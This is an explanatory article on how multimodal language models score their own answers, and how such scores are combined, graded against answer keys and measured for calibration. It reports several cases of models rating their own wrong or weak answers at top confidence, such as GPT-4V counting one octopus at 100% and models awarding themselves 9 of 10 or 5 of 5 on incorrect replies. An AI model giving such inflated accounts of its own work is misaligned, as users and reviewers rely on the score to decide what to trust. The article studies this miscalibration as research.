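# Self-reported confidence scores from multimodal models

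## What it means for a model to score its own answer

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images or video as well as text. A user who asks it a question about a picture can also ask it to grade its answer, either with a single number for how likely the answer is to be right or with marks on a list of criteria. This grade is a self-reported confidence score. These scores are of interest because multimodal models write wrong answers as fluently as correct ones, so a reader who cannot check the picture has little else to judge an answer by.

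In December 2023, two researchers at the University of Groningen showed GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, a photograph of five octopuses. They asked for the number of octopuses and a confidence score between 0 and 100%. The reply was "1 octopus (confidence 100%)". Google's Gemini Pro Vision counted two, also at 100%. Their paper, *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024), uses 39 such questions, all about private photographs from Japan, so the exact images could not have been in the training data. Some of the scores made more sense. For a picture taken at the Atomic Bomb Dome, GPT-4V named Hiroshima with 90% confidence. For a flock of birds too dense to count, it declined to give a number and wrote 0%. This score is hard to interpret, because declining was a reasonable answer and the 0% seems to apply to a count the model never made.

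A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it handles as lists of numbers. It writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. In the common design for multimodal models, a second network (the vision encoder) converts the image into "visual tokens" of the same numerical form, which the language model receives before the question. The model then generates its answer token by token, as it would for text alone, and generates its confidence score the same way. Nothing in this mechanism forces a score such as "100%" to depend on the image, and the answer need not depend on it either. In *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which replacing the image with a blank frame often hardly changed the probabilities of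 the possible answers.

### Four signals of confidence

The octopus figure is a *stated confidence*, which is a confidence the model writes out as text. It can be a number or a phrase such as "highly likely". *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) calls these the numeric and linguistic forms. The prompt can ask for the confidence along with the answer or afterwards. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) also tried pasting the question and answer into a new chat and asking how likely the answer was to be correct, on the theory that people spot errors more easily in someone else's work than in their own. These methods need only text input and output, so they work on any model.

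A *rubric self-score* is the set of marks a model gives its own answer on named criteria (typically accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and evidence support), or a single number that combines them. It too needs only text. Judge models use similar rubrics, but usually to grade material they did not write. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of judge models for image tasks, uses separate prompts for criteria that include visual grounding, clarity, relevance, completeness and trustworthiness. In *CLIMB* (2026), a system that looks up documents to help answer questions about images, a model gives each retrieved passage separate scores from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity and consistency with the image.

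*Token probabilities* require no question to the model at all. The model has already assigned a probability to each token of its answer, and if the answer to input $x$ consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, their product

$$c(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

is the probability of that exact wording. The weakness lies in the word "wording". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, note that a claim with many possible paraphrases may get a low probability in each of them, however sure the claim itself is. The failure runs the other way too. In the sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from Xiong and colleagues, every word follows naturally from the ones before it, and the sentence is false.

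One way round this is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability behind the word "yes" or "true" instead of the word itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, named this quantity P(True). Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a version that ignores every other token the model might have written:

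$$\hat{c} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

P(True) takes its score from the model's internal probabilities, although its prompt resembles a request for stated confidence. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared P(True) with written confidence figures on twelve open-weight multimodal models. The probability that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one averaged 0.71 with P(True) and 0.60 with written figures, where 0.5 is random guessing.

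The last signal is *agreement among repeated answers*. The user puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many of the new answers $\hat{Y}_i$ match the original answer $\tilde{Y}$:

$$C = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

Matching is easy for one-word answers. For longer ones, researchers usually have another model decide whether two differently worded replies mean the same thing. Measuring agreement needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of computation. Seifi and colleagues count eleven passes through the model, ten for the samples and one for the original answer. Agreement also cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time, such as a wrong count of one octopus. In the same study, ten samples contained an average of about 1.4 distinct meanings on one multiple-choice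 test and 2.3 on the other.

| Signal | What the user reads | Needs token probabilities? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A number or phrase in the reply | No | None, or one more call |
| Rubric self-score | Marks on named criteria | No | None, or one more call |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the answer, or behind a "yes" | Yes | None, or one more pass |
| Agreement among answers | The share of repeated answers that match | No | Several more answers, often five to ten |

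The third column matters because the company that runs a closed model decides what users can see. OpenAI returns token probabilities for some models, and its *Using logprobs* (2023) explains how to request them. But in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on the company's forum, a developer reported that GPT-5 series models reject such requests with an error to the effect that reasoning models do not support them. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that those two models returned no probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' reports about particular models, and the policy may change again. Where the probabilities are missing, an outsider can work with the model's text and ask for more of it.

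### A correct answer and a good answer

Stated confidence concerns only whether the answer is true. Xiong and colleagues defined it this way in a note at the end of every prompt: "The confidence indicates how likely you think your answer is true." A rubric has several criteria, and only some of them concern truth. The earlier answer "one octopus" is wrong, but it is relevant because it answers the question, complete because the question had only one part, and unambiguous. A grader who missed the other four animals has no reason to deduct marks, and a grader who saw them can deduct marks only for accuracy and evidence.

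What happens to the total depends on the weights. The instructions to the judge model in *EvoLM* (2026), a work on training language models against rubrics, include an example with factual accuracy at 0.4, completeness at 0.35 and clarity at 0.25. A fully correct, clear answer that misses some edge cases comes to 0.86 there. With the same weights, a false answer that is complete and beautifully clear gets

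$$0 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.35 + 1 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

and so does a true answer that covers half the ground and is nearly unreadable:

$$1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

Somebody who sees only the 0.60 cannot tell which of the two is on the screen.

Even the criterion with "correctness" in its name may not measure the chance of being correct. In another example from the *EvoLM* instructions, a solution with the right approach and an arithmetic slip in the last step earns 0.8 for correctness. A teacher might well give it that mark, but 0.8 is far too high as an estimate of the chance that the final answer is right.

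Some rubric items deliberately ignore whether the answer is true. *RuCL* (2026), which uses rubrics to train multimodal models in reasoning, has an item that gives full marks when the final answer follows from the reasoning before it, "even if the answer is factually wrong". Its clarity item deducts marks for excessive hedging when the visual evidence is clear. Both are sensible standards for reasoning. But a model that misreads a picture may treat the evidence as clear when it isn't, and the clarity item then rewards it for leaving out the "maybe" that would have warned the reader.

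An answer can also be correct without being supported by the evidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues worry about a model that answers a question on a price chart or an earnings table from the wording alone, without using the figure. If the answer happens to be right, it would deserve full marks for accuracy and none for evidence support. A reviewer would still have good reason to distrust it, because the same habit will produce a wrong answer on the next chart that departs from the usual pattern. A single confidence score can't show this problem, though separate scores for accuracy and evidence support could in principle.

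### From text models to GPT-4V

The idea predates multimodal chatbots, and early work used only text. In May 2022, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence alongside its answers to arithmetic problems. The training labels were GPT-3's own success rates on each type of problem, so if it got a fifth of one type right, every answer of that type was labeled about 20%. They trained it on addition and subtraction and tested it on other material. On questions with several acceptable answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), the stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0%, against 37.4% for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, the stated confidence did worse than the token probability (15.5% against 10.4%) and no better than a constant guess. The work showed that a model can learn to state usable confidence in words, but not that this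 is generally better than using token probabilities.

Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. They tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. Larger models judged their own answers better, and judgement also improved when a model saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them. The probabilities matched accuracy well when the prompt contained worked examples, and less well when it didn't. The team also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. This worked within a subject but carried over only partly to new ones.

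Unlike raw language models, the chatbots released to the public had been trained further on human preferences, which tends to make token probabilities match accuracy less well. Several were also closed. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) therefore asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence. The stated figures usually matched accuracy better than the models' probabilities did. On a set of science exam questions, ChatGPT's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.256 using probabilities and 0.234 using stated confidence. The gap fell to 0.065 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Because many of the models did not reveal their token probabilities, the team estimated them by sampling ten answers, so the stated figures were compared with something closer to agreement among repeated answers.

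Xiong and colleagues, working at almost the same time, got less encouraging results on commonsense, arithmetic, law and ethics questions. The models' stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, and their accuracy was well below that. Methods with access to a model's internals separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than stated confidence did (0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison, where 0.5 is chance), but both were close to guessing.

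OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, dated 25 September 2023, accompanied the release of image input to the general public. Blind and low-vision people had already tried the model through Be My AI, a tool that describes photographs, and one of them complained that it had "very confidently" reported a menu item that wasn't on the menu. Expert testers also found factual errors stated in an authoritative tone. Nobody in these cases had asked for a score, and the model's confidence showed only in its wording. Within three months, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked for a number. Broad tests on images and video came later, and *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its evaluation as the first comprehensive one. Several generations of models have since succeeded GPT-4V, including GPT-4o, the GPT-5 series and GPT-6.

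### What people do with the scores

The most common proposal is to let the score decide which answers go to a person. Khanmohammadi and colleagues, some of them at JPMorgan, describe the case of financial analysts who want a model to clear routine questions about charts. A model that is right 80% of the time is wrong on twenty answers in every hundred. If all hundred carry the same confidence, the analyst has to recheck every one, and the model has saved no work. A useful score would let the firm pass the high ones and review the rest. It would have to be a good deal better than what they got by asking five open-weight models to assess their own answers, since between 87% and 94% of the mistakes, depending on the test, came with a confidence above 0.8. (Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, solved the problem without any score: the user can leave the session at any moment and connect to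 a human volunteer.)

A system can also abstain, which suits cases where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Seifi and colleagues give medical diagnosis and driving as examples. For doubtful answers, they also list an extra verification step and a stronger model as options. These uses place different requirements on the score. A firm that accepts every answer scored above 0.9 needs answers scored 0.9 to be right roughly nine times in ten, whereas a reviewer with time to check fifty answers only needs the scores to identify the worst fifty.

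A system can also use the score to decide when to search. Looking up documents for every question is slow and often pointless, so Xie and colleagues, at Amazon, had a text model search only when its confidence was low. On a set of trivia questions, it ran 58% of the searches and kept 95% of the gain in accuracy that searching could bring. The confidence scores came from token probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a closed model that can only report its confidence as text. *CLIMB* applies confidence-guided search to questions about images. A retrieved passage can be relevant and precisely detailed but still contradict the image, so the paper's rubric scores agreement with the image separately.

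## How the rubric prompt works and how five scores become one

A rubric prompt gives a multimodal model an image, a question and an answer, and instructs it to score the answer on listed criteria using a set scale. No published study seems to have had GPT-4V score its own answers on exactly accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and evidence support, so the wording below is only an illustration.

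> Look at the image again, then read the question and your answer. For accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and evidence support, give a short reason and a mark from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Report the average of the five marks as your confidence.

Most of the rubric prompt's parts appear in published prompts. In *Optimizing GPT-4 Turbo Diagnostic Accuracy in Neuroradiology through Prompt Engineering*, GPT-4 Turbo had to give a confidence level for each of five possible diagnoses, based on the difficulty of the task, consistency with its training data and consistency across its outputs. A model can't look up its training data, so it can only guess at that part. In the "confidence evaluator" prompt from *Synergy-of-Thoughts* (2024), a single score from 0 to 5 covers reasonability, relevance, accuracy and coherence. But the sample reply in that prompt gives a 3 because three of five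 trivia answers looked right. A 3 may therefore be either a count of correct answers or an opinion of a passage.

### What goes in and what comes out

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *PROMETHEUS-VISION*, trained a model to grade other models' answers about pictures. It receives the image, the user's instruction, the answer, a rubric that describes every mark from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. It writes feedback and then gives a mark. A model that grades itself gets the same inputs except the reference answer, since nobody who had the correct answer would need a confidence score. This is a serious loss because a reference answer can reveal an object that the grader overlooked, and without one the model has only the same reading of the image that produced its answer.

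Next, the model works through the criteria. *G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to grade captions, and its prompt lists the steps: study the image, read some captions written by people, compare the new caption with both, judge what it covers and what is superfluous, and only then choose a mark. For video, the model gets three still frames (first, middle and last) side by side in one picture. The clips are shorter than ten seconds, but an event between two frames still doesn't appear in the picture, so a caption that leaves it out can get full marks for completeness.

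The marks come out as text, often in a fixed format so that a program can extract them. The sample prompt in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) requests a brief justification for each criterion and then all the marks in JSON, a standard data format. If token probabilities are available, the program can replace the written mark with an average over all the marks the model might have written, each weighted by its probability $p(i)$:

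$$E(s) = \sum_i i \, p(i)$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a 5 and 0.4 to a 4, the mark becomes 4.6. Tong and colleagues found that this weighting brought the ranking of captions slightly closer to that of human experts.

The last step is to combine the scores. A program can calculate the total, or the model can write one itself, which need not be an average. In *JUDGE ANYTHING* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge model gives an overall score that takes its earlier scores into account, but the prompts contain no formula for combining them.

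### The five criteria

Suppose a model has to grade "1 octopus", GPT-4V's reply to a photograph of five octopuses. *Accuracy* means that the answer is true, and to check it, the model has to recount the octopuses in the picture. Checking some answers also requires outside knowledge. For example, a photograph of the Atomic Bomb Dome may contain nothing that identifies the city as Hiroshima. *Relevance* means that the answer addresses the question. The model can check this by comparing the two texts, and "1 octopus" passes. *Clarity* means that a reader can understand the answer easily and in only one way, which the model can also check from the text alone.

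*Completeness* means that the answer covers everything the question asked for. The model can list the parts of a narrow question and check each one, but for "describe this picture" it has to know everything important in the picture. If it missed an object while answering, it will probably miss it again while grading. *Evidence support* means that there are good grounds for the answer, though what counts as grounds is less obvious.

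A model can judge relevance and clarity, and often completeness, without seeing the image, so it could still give sensible scores for them if the image were blank.

### Where the criteria come from

The criteria come from forms that people fill in. *Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2023) introduced CLEAR, a form for grading chatbots' answers to health questions. The letters stand for completeness, lack of false information, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. "Appropriateness" here means that the text is clear, concise and easy to understand, so the five items match the five criteria of the illustrative prompt one to one. CLEAR draws on older instruments for health leaflets and public information, including DISCERN, the Clear Communication Index of the US Centers for Disease Control and the Patient Education Materials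 Assessment Tool.

Judge models took over similar lists, with some merging and splitting:

| Criterion | CLEAR, by Sallam and colleagues | G-VEval, by Tong and colleagues | Judge Anything, by Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Lack of false information | Accuracy | Trustworthiness |
| Relevance | Relevance | Relevance | Relevance |
| Completeness | Completeness | Completeness | Completeness |
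| Clarity | Appropriateness | Conciseness | Clarity |
| Evidence support | Evidence | None | Part of trustworthiness |

Judge Anything also scores creativity and coherence. G-VEval has no separate item for evidence, which makes sense for captions because the video is the only evidence, and the accuracy item already covers agreement with it.

In the CLEAR pilot, 32 health professionals graded eight statements written for the purpose. One, which claimed that smoking is completely harmless, rightly averaged 1.03 out of 5 for lack of false information. But it also averaged 1.28 for relevance and 1.44 for appropriateness, although it is on topic and unambiguous. This looks like a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression affects the mark for every criterion. The effect was useful here because it kept the total to about 6 out of 25, a fair warning about a dangerous falsehood. A model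 that applied the definitions literally would give the statement top marks for relevance and appropriateness, and the higher total would be a much weaker warning.

Specialists don't always agree on what the items mean, either. In *ChatGPT Performance in Diagnostic Clinical Microbiology Laboratory-Oriented Case Scenarios*, Sallam, Al-Salahat and Al-Ajlouni (2023) had two certified microbiologists grade ten answers by ChatGPT-4. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.70 for completeness, 0.49 for lack of false information and 0.29 for relevance. Yilmaz Muluk and Olcucu (2024) used CLEAR in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Primary Prevention* but acknowledged that it still needed validation against the older instruments. *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine* also says CLEAR needs this validation, and adds that the pilot relied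 on a small and uniform group of raters. Researchers have continued to use the form. In *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline*, six specialists applied it to ChatGPT-4.1, Claude 4.0 and two other models. People did the grading in all these studies, so they don't show that a model can use the form to grade its own work.

### Support from what?

In CLEAR, "evidence-based" refers to medical science. When the input includes an image, the phrase can have at least three meanings, and a prompt with only the words "evidence support" doesn't specify which one to use.

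The most natural reading of this item is that the picture itself supports the answer, but the item then overlaps heavily with accuracy. *ONLY* (2025), a paper on reducing false descriptions, had GPT-4V mark other models' descriptions from 1 to 10 and defined accuracy as consistency with the image, so one mark covers both criteria. In *Revolution or risk*, four radiologists graded GPT-4V's readings of medical images for "truthfulness", which required that the information be valid and up to date and that the findings be visible in the image. An answer can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a model might correctly describe the usual signs of pneumonia but attribute them to an X-ray that shows none of them.

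Support can also come from retrieved text, such as an encyclopedia entry for a building in the photograph, but even a reliable entry can be about the wrong building.

The third meaning is support from the model's own description of the picture, which can easily mislead. A model that writes "the image shows a single octopus on a rock" and then checks "1 octopus" against that sentence will find strong support. Lee and colleagues point out a similar danger with judges that can't take images. These judges rely on a caption from another model, so any error in the caption carries over into the score. In self-grading, the same model describes the picture, answers the question and judges the answer, so the description and the answer are likely to share mistakes.

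*VERITAS* (2025), a system for cleaning up training data, avoids part of this problem by first running separate tools on the image. One lists the objects it recognises and another reads any printed text. The models that write the critiques receive both outputs, which gives them something to check against that they did not write. A list of objects is of limited help, though, with a question about how the objects relate to each other.

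### Choices in the design

The model can grade its answer in the same reply or in a second pass. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a single reply, in which the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and ends with a confidence between 0 and 1. This adds only some extra text. *CritiCal* (2025) has a second-pass prompt for yes/no questions, which shows the model its earlier responses and asks it to reassess them, then give a "refined answer" and a confidence from 0 to 100 in that answer. If the answer has changed, the new score doesn't apply to the original answer, so anyone testing self-scores has to track which answer each score belongs to.

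A second pass can continue the same conversation or start a new one. In the same conversation, the model has access to the reasoning that led to its answer, including any misreading of the image. A new conversation removes that reasoning, and the prompt can even present the answer as someone else's, as the prompt in *Synergy-of-Thoughts* does. The user must attach the image again in a new conversation, because without it the model can only judge whether the answer sounds likely.

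The order of reasons and marks matters. A model writes one token after another, so its reasons can influence the mark only if they come first. Tong and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely GPT-4o's ranking of captions matched that of human experts, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 100 a perfect match. The full prompt reached 60.4. Without the written reason the score fell to 52.4, and without the list of steps it fell to 50.2. In this test GPT-4o compared the captions with captions written by people and never saw the images, so the gain may not carry over to checking a claim against a picture. Some systems, such as FLEUR, an earlier caption grader that Tong and colleagues describe, save computation by giving the mark first and explaining it only in response to a further prompt.

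Two studies favour different scales, but their results conflict less than they seem to because their methods differed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models grade the same 150 text items on three scales. Agreement between the students and the models, where 1 would mean identical marks, was 0.853 on a scale of 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. In *G-VEval*, 0–100 clearly beat 1–5, by 60.4 to 54.4. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, whereas the 1–5 scale in *G-VEval* had only whole numbers. They also measured how close the marks were, while *G-VEval* measured whether the captions came out in the same order. Both studies had models grade material produced mostly or entirely by others, so neither shows which scale is best for self-scores.

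A finer scale doesn't help if the model uses only one part of it. In *Comparing the Efficacy of GPT-4 and Chat-GPT in Mental Health Care* (2024), both models rated their own replies to people seeking psychological support and nearly always gave themselves 9 out of 10. Human raters scored ChatGPT's replies 2.4 points lower and GPT-4's 0.7 points lower. *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* used a scale of 1–5 on a Polish vascular surgery examination. GPT-4o got four of the first twelve questions wrong and gave itself a 5 on each of them. Its only score of 4 in those twelve was for a correct answer.

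One remedy is to describe what each mark means. In Judge Anything, a 3 for trustworthiness means an answer is generally accurate with some minor errors. This works for a paragraph but not for "1 octopus", which is either right or wrong, so the marks in between have no meaning. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) describes bands of confidence instead of bands of quality. Its prompt is for choosing the better of two answers, with 0.0–0.3 for a very uncertain choice and 0.9–1.0 for a very confident one. It also tells the judge to consider how sure it is of its "visual interpretation". That question would be worth including in a self-score prompt, because it separates doubt about the picture from doubt about the wording.

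More specific questions can help too. Pu and colleagues gave judge models a checklist for each task in addition to the general rubric. On tasks that involve understanding text, images, audio or video, the correlation between Gemini 1.5 Pro's marks and human marks rose from 0.565 to 0.745, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.576 to 0.623. But people chose those checklist items by hand, and a user with a new photograph has no such list.

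The illustrative prompt also collects all five marks at once, which makes each mark depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared marks from a single call with marks from a separate call for each criterion. With three criteria on a 1–5 scale, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B gave the same three marks both ways in only 41% of cases. Chance variation can't explain this, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a run. Special training raised the 41% to 59%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its judges one criterion at a time for a similar reason, citing research on halo effects that goes back to 1920. Separate calls prevent the other criteria from influencing a mark, but they don't necessarily make it more accurate. They also mean processing the image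 five times to mark a picture on five criteria.

### From five marks to one

Suppose the model looks again, sees that its answer is false, and finds it relevant, complete, clear and well supported. The marks are 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5, with accuracy the 1. The average, and the same average moved to a scale from 0 to 1, are

$$\frac{1+5+5+5+5}{5} = 4.2, \qquad \frac{4.2-1}{5-1} = 0.80$$

(The subtraction is necessary because the lowest possible mark is 1. Dividing 4.2 by 5 would give 0.84, and the worst possible answer would still get 0.20.)

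The model correctly recognises that the answer is false, yet it reports a confidence of 0.80. The instruments designed for human raters have the same weakness in principle. CLEAR originally added up the marks, and this answer's total of 21 falls into its top category, "very good". The microbiology study averaged the marks instead and labelled everything from 4.20 upwards "excellent", which includes this answer. This rarely matters with human raters, because the halo effect lowers their other marks for a false answer. A model that scores each criterion separately, as careful prompt design encourages, lacks that protection.

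Adding criteria lets an inaccurate answer score even higher. If an answer gets the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks on everything else, the rescaled average with $n$ criteria is $(n-1)/n$, so a ten-item rubric would give 0.90. The 5 for evidence support in the example is also questionable. If "support" means support from the picture, a false claim about the picture can't have any, and the mark should be 1. The average then drops to 3.4, or 0.60 after rescaling, which is still too high for an answer the model itself marked as inaccurate.

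The obvious alternative is to take the lowest mark, which gives 1, or 0 after rescaling. *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, in which two pharmacology researchers graded answers about photographs of medicines, similarly summarises its bottom mark as "inaccurate, imprecise or unclear", so one failure is enough. The drawback is that a true answer that leaves out half of what the user wanted gets the same 0 as a false one, and a single stray low mark can give a good answer a low score.

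The harmonic mean is a compromise that low marks pull down more than high marks pull up:

$$\frac{5}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}} = \frac{5}{1.8} \approx 2.78$$

After rescaling, this is 0.44. But the same judgement of the same answer can give a different figure on another scale. On a scale of 1–10, the lowest mark for accuracy and the highest for the rest have a harmonic mean of 3.57, which rescales to 0.29. If the lowest mark is 0, the formula divides by zero, and the usual convention is to set the result to 0.

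| Marks for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, evidence | Average | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, otherwise perfect: 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| True but very incomplete: 5, 5, 1, 5, 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 |
| True but poor in every other way: 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

The first three rules give the false answer and the incomplete one identical scores. Any formula that treats the five criteria alike will do the same, because the two answers have the same set of marks on different criteria. The average even scores the false answer far above the true but badly written one.

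Unequal weights can fix this, but only if they favour accuracy. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose judge grades each rubric item in a separate call, weights each item's score by the judge's confidence in that score. This is sensible there, because the judge has the correct answer in front of it. For self-scores, it could backfire. Suppose a model gives its answer 0 for accuracy but, being unsure what the picture shows, has a confidence of only 0.3 in that score, and gives full marks with full confidence for the other four criteria. The weighted mean is

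$$\frac{0.3 \times 0 + 4 \times 1}{0.3 + 4} \approx 0.93$$

and the doubt about the picture has raised the score. Another way out is to give up the claim that the combined number is a probability. *CLIMB* does this, and uses its score to decide whether a revised answer is better than the previous one and when to stop revising.

Using the accuracy score alone gives 0 for the false answer and 1 for both true ones, which is the right order for anyone deciding what to believe. This score works as a stated confidence on a five-step scale, provided the model uses it to rate how likely the answer is to be true rather than how close it is to the truth. A program can still display the other four scores beside it, so that a user who sees a low completeness score knows to ask a follow-up question.

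## How self-scores are compared with correct answers

Suppose a multimodal model answers ten questions about photographs and gives each answer a confidence score. It scores six answers 0.9, and three of those are right. It scores the other four 0.7, and one of those is right. The average score is 0.82 but only 40% of the answers are right, so the scores are much too high and the model has poor *calibration*, which is how closely scores match accuracy. The answers scored 0.9 are right twice as often as those scored 0.7, so the model's *discrimination*, or how well its scores rank right answers above wrong ones, is a little better than chance. Both measures rely on the ten answers having been marked correctly.

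### Marking the answers

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, since a program only has to compare letters. But a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and its lucky guesses are marked the same as well-founded answers. The wording of a question can also give the answer away. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models the questions from 18 image benchmarks without the images. The models got 51.2% right on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge, and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams. A confidence score that matches the accuracy on such questions may have little to do with how well the model reads pictures.

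The answer key may also be wrong. In the same audit, all twelve models failed 695 of the 23,250 questions, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of these were faulty. Some had a wrong reference answer, some were ambiguous, and for others the scoring program couldn't recognise a right answer.

For short written answers, a program can look for an exact match in a list of accepted answers. This method mostly errs by rejecting correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave 141 answers to text questions to human markers, who accepted 115. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, wrongly rejected 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

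Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked by hand every trivia answer their program had marked wrong. The program had treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different people, and the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight. After they made corrections and dropped one disputed question, accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for one model and from 0.88 to 0.919 for the other. They didn't recheck the answers the program had accepted, so the corrections could only raise accuracy. Such corrections matter because a right answer with a confidence score of 0.95 looks like overconfidence if it is marked wrong.

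Human markers can recognise paraphrases and look up facts, but they cost more and don't always agree. In Feng and colleagues' main test, agreement between the two annotators was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, report 0.88 and 0.75 for two sets of trivia answers. Of the 67 papers they surveyed on uncertainty in generated text, only six used human marking, while 26 used a judge model, the most common method. Of the 61 papers that used automated marking, 14 had compared it with human marks.

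A judge model grades answers much more accurately when it has a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even a small model could compare an answer with a reference about as reliably as a person. Without a reference, judges agreed less with people, and in more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted a wrong answer. With the reference "5" for the octopus photograph, a judge only has to compare that number with the one in the model's answer.

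However, the judge can score a correct answer too low if the reference list omits it. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that people considered correct but the reference-based labels counted as wrong. Judges with only the references gave these answers an average of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, and judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

### Why long answers need marking claim by claim

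A description of a photograph may contain a dozen statements, of which ten are true. Neither "right" nor "wrong" is a fair mark for the whole, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the correctness of a long paragraph can be ill-defined. The confidence score is ambiguous too. If an answer contains five independent claims and each has a 0.9 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

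$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

so a score of 0.9 is right for each claim and much too high for the complete answer.

The usual solution is to split the answer into claims and mark each one. Meyer and colleagues asked a model for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for every claim. A second model, which couldn't see the confidences, compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article and labelled it supported, contradicted or impossible to decide. It labelled 20 claims contradicted, but a check by hand overturned 15 of these, leaving 83 supported claims, 12 undecided and five contradicted. The average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, but five errors are far too few for a firm estimate of the gap. With images, the marker also needs a source that covers the details of the picture, such as the number of octopuses in a private photograph,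 which an encyclopedia article wouldn't include.

### Expected and net calibration error

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the accuracy. It sorts $N$ answers by score into $M$ groups, called bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average score in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

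Xuan and colleagues use ten bins in their tests of multimodal models. With ten bins, the 0.9s and the 0.7s from the example fall into different bins, and

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.5 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.25 - 0.7| = 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42$$

ECE ignores whether the scores are too high or too low. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro therefore proposed the *Net Calibration Error* (NCE), which leaves out the absolute value:

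$$\text{NCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

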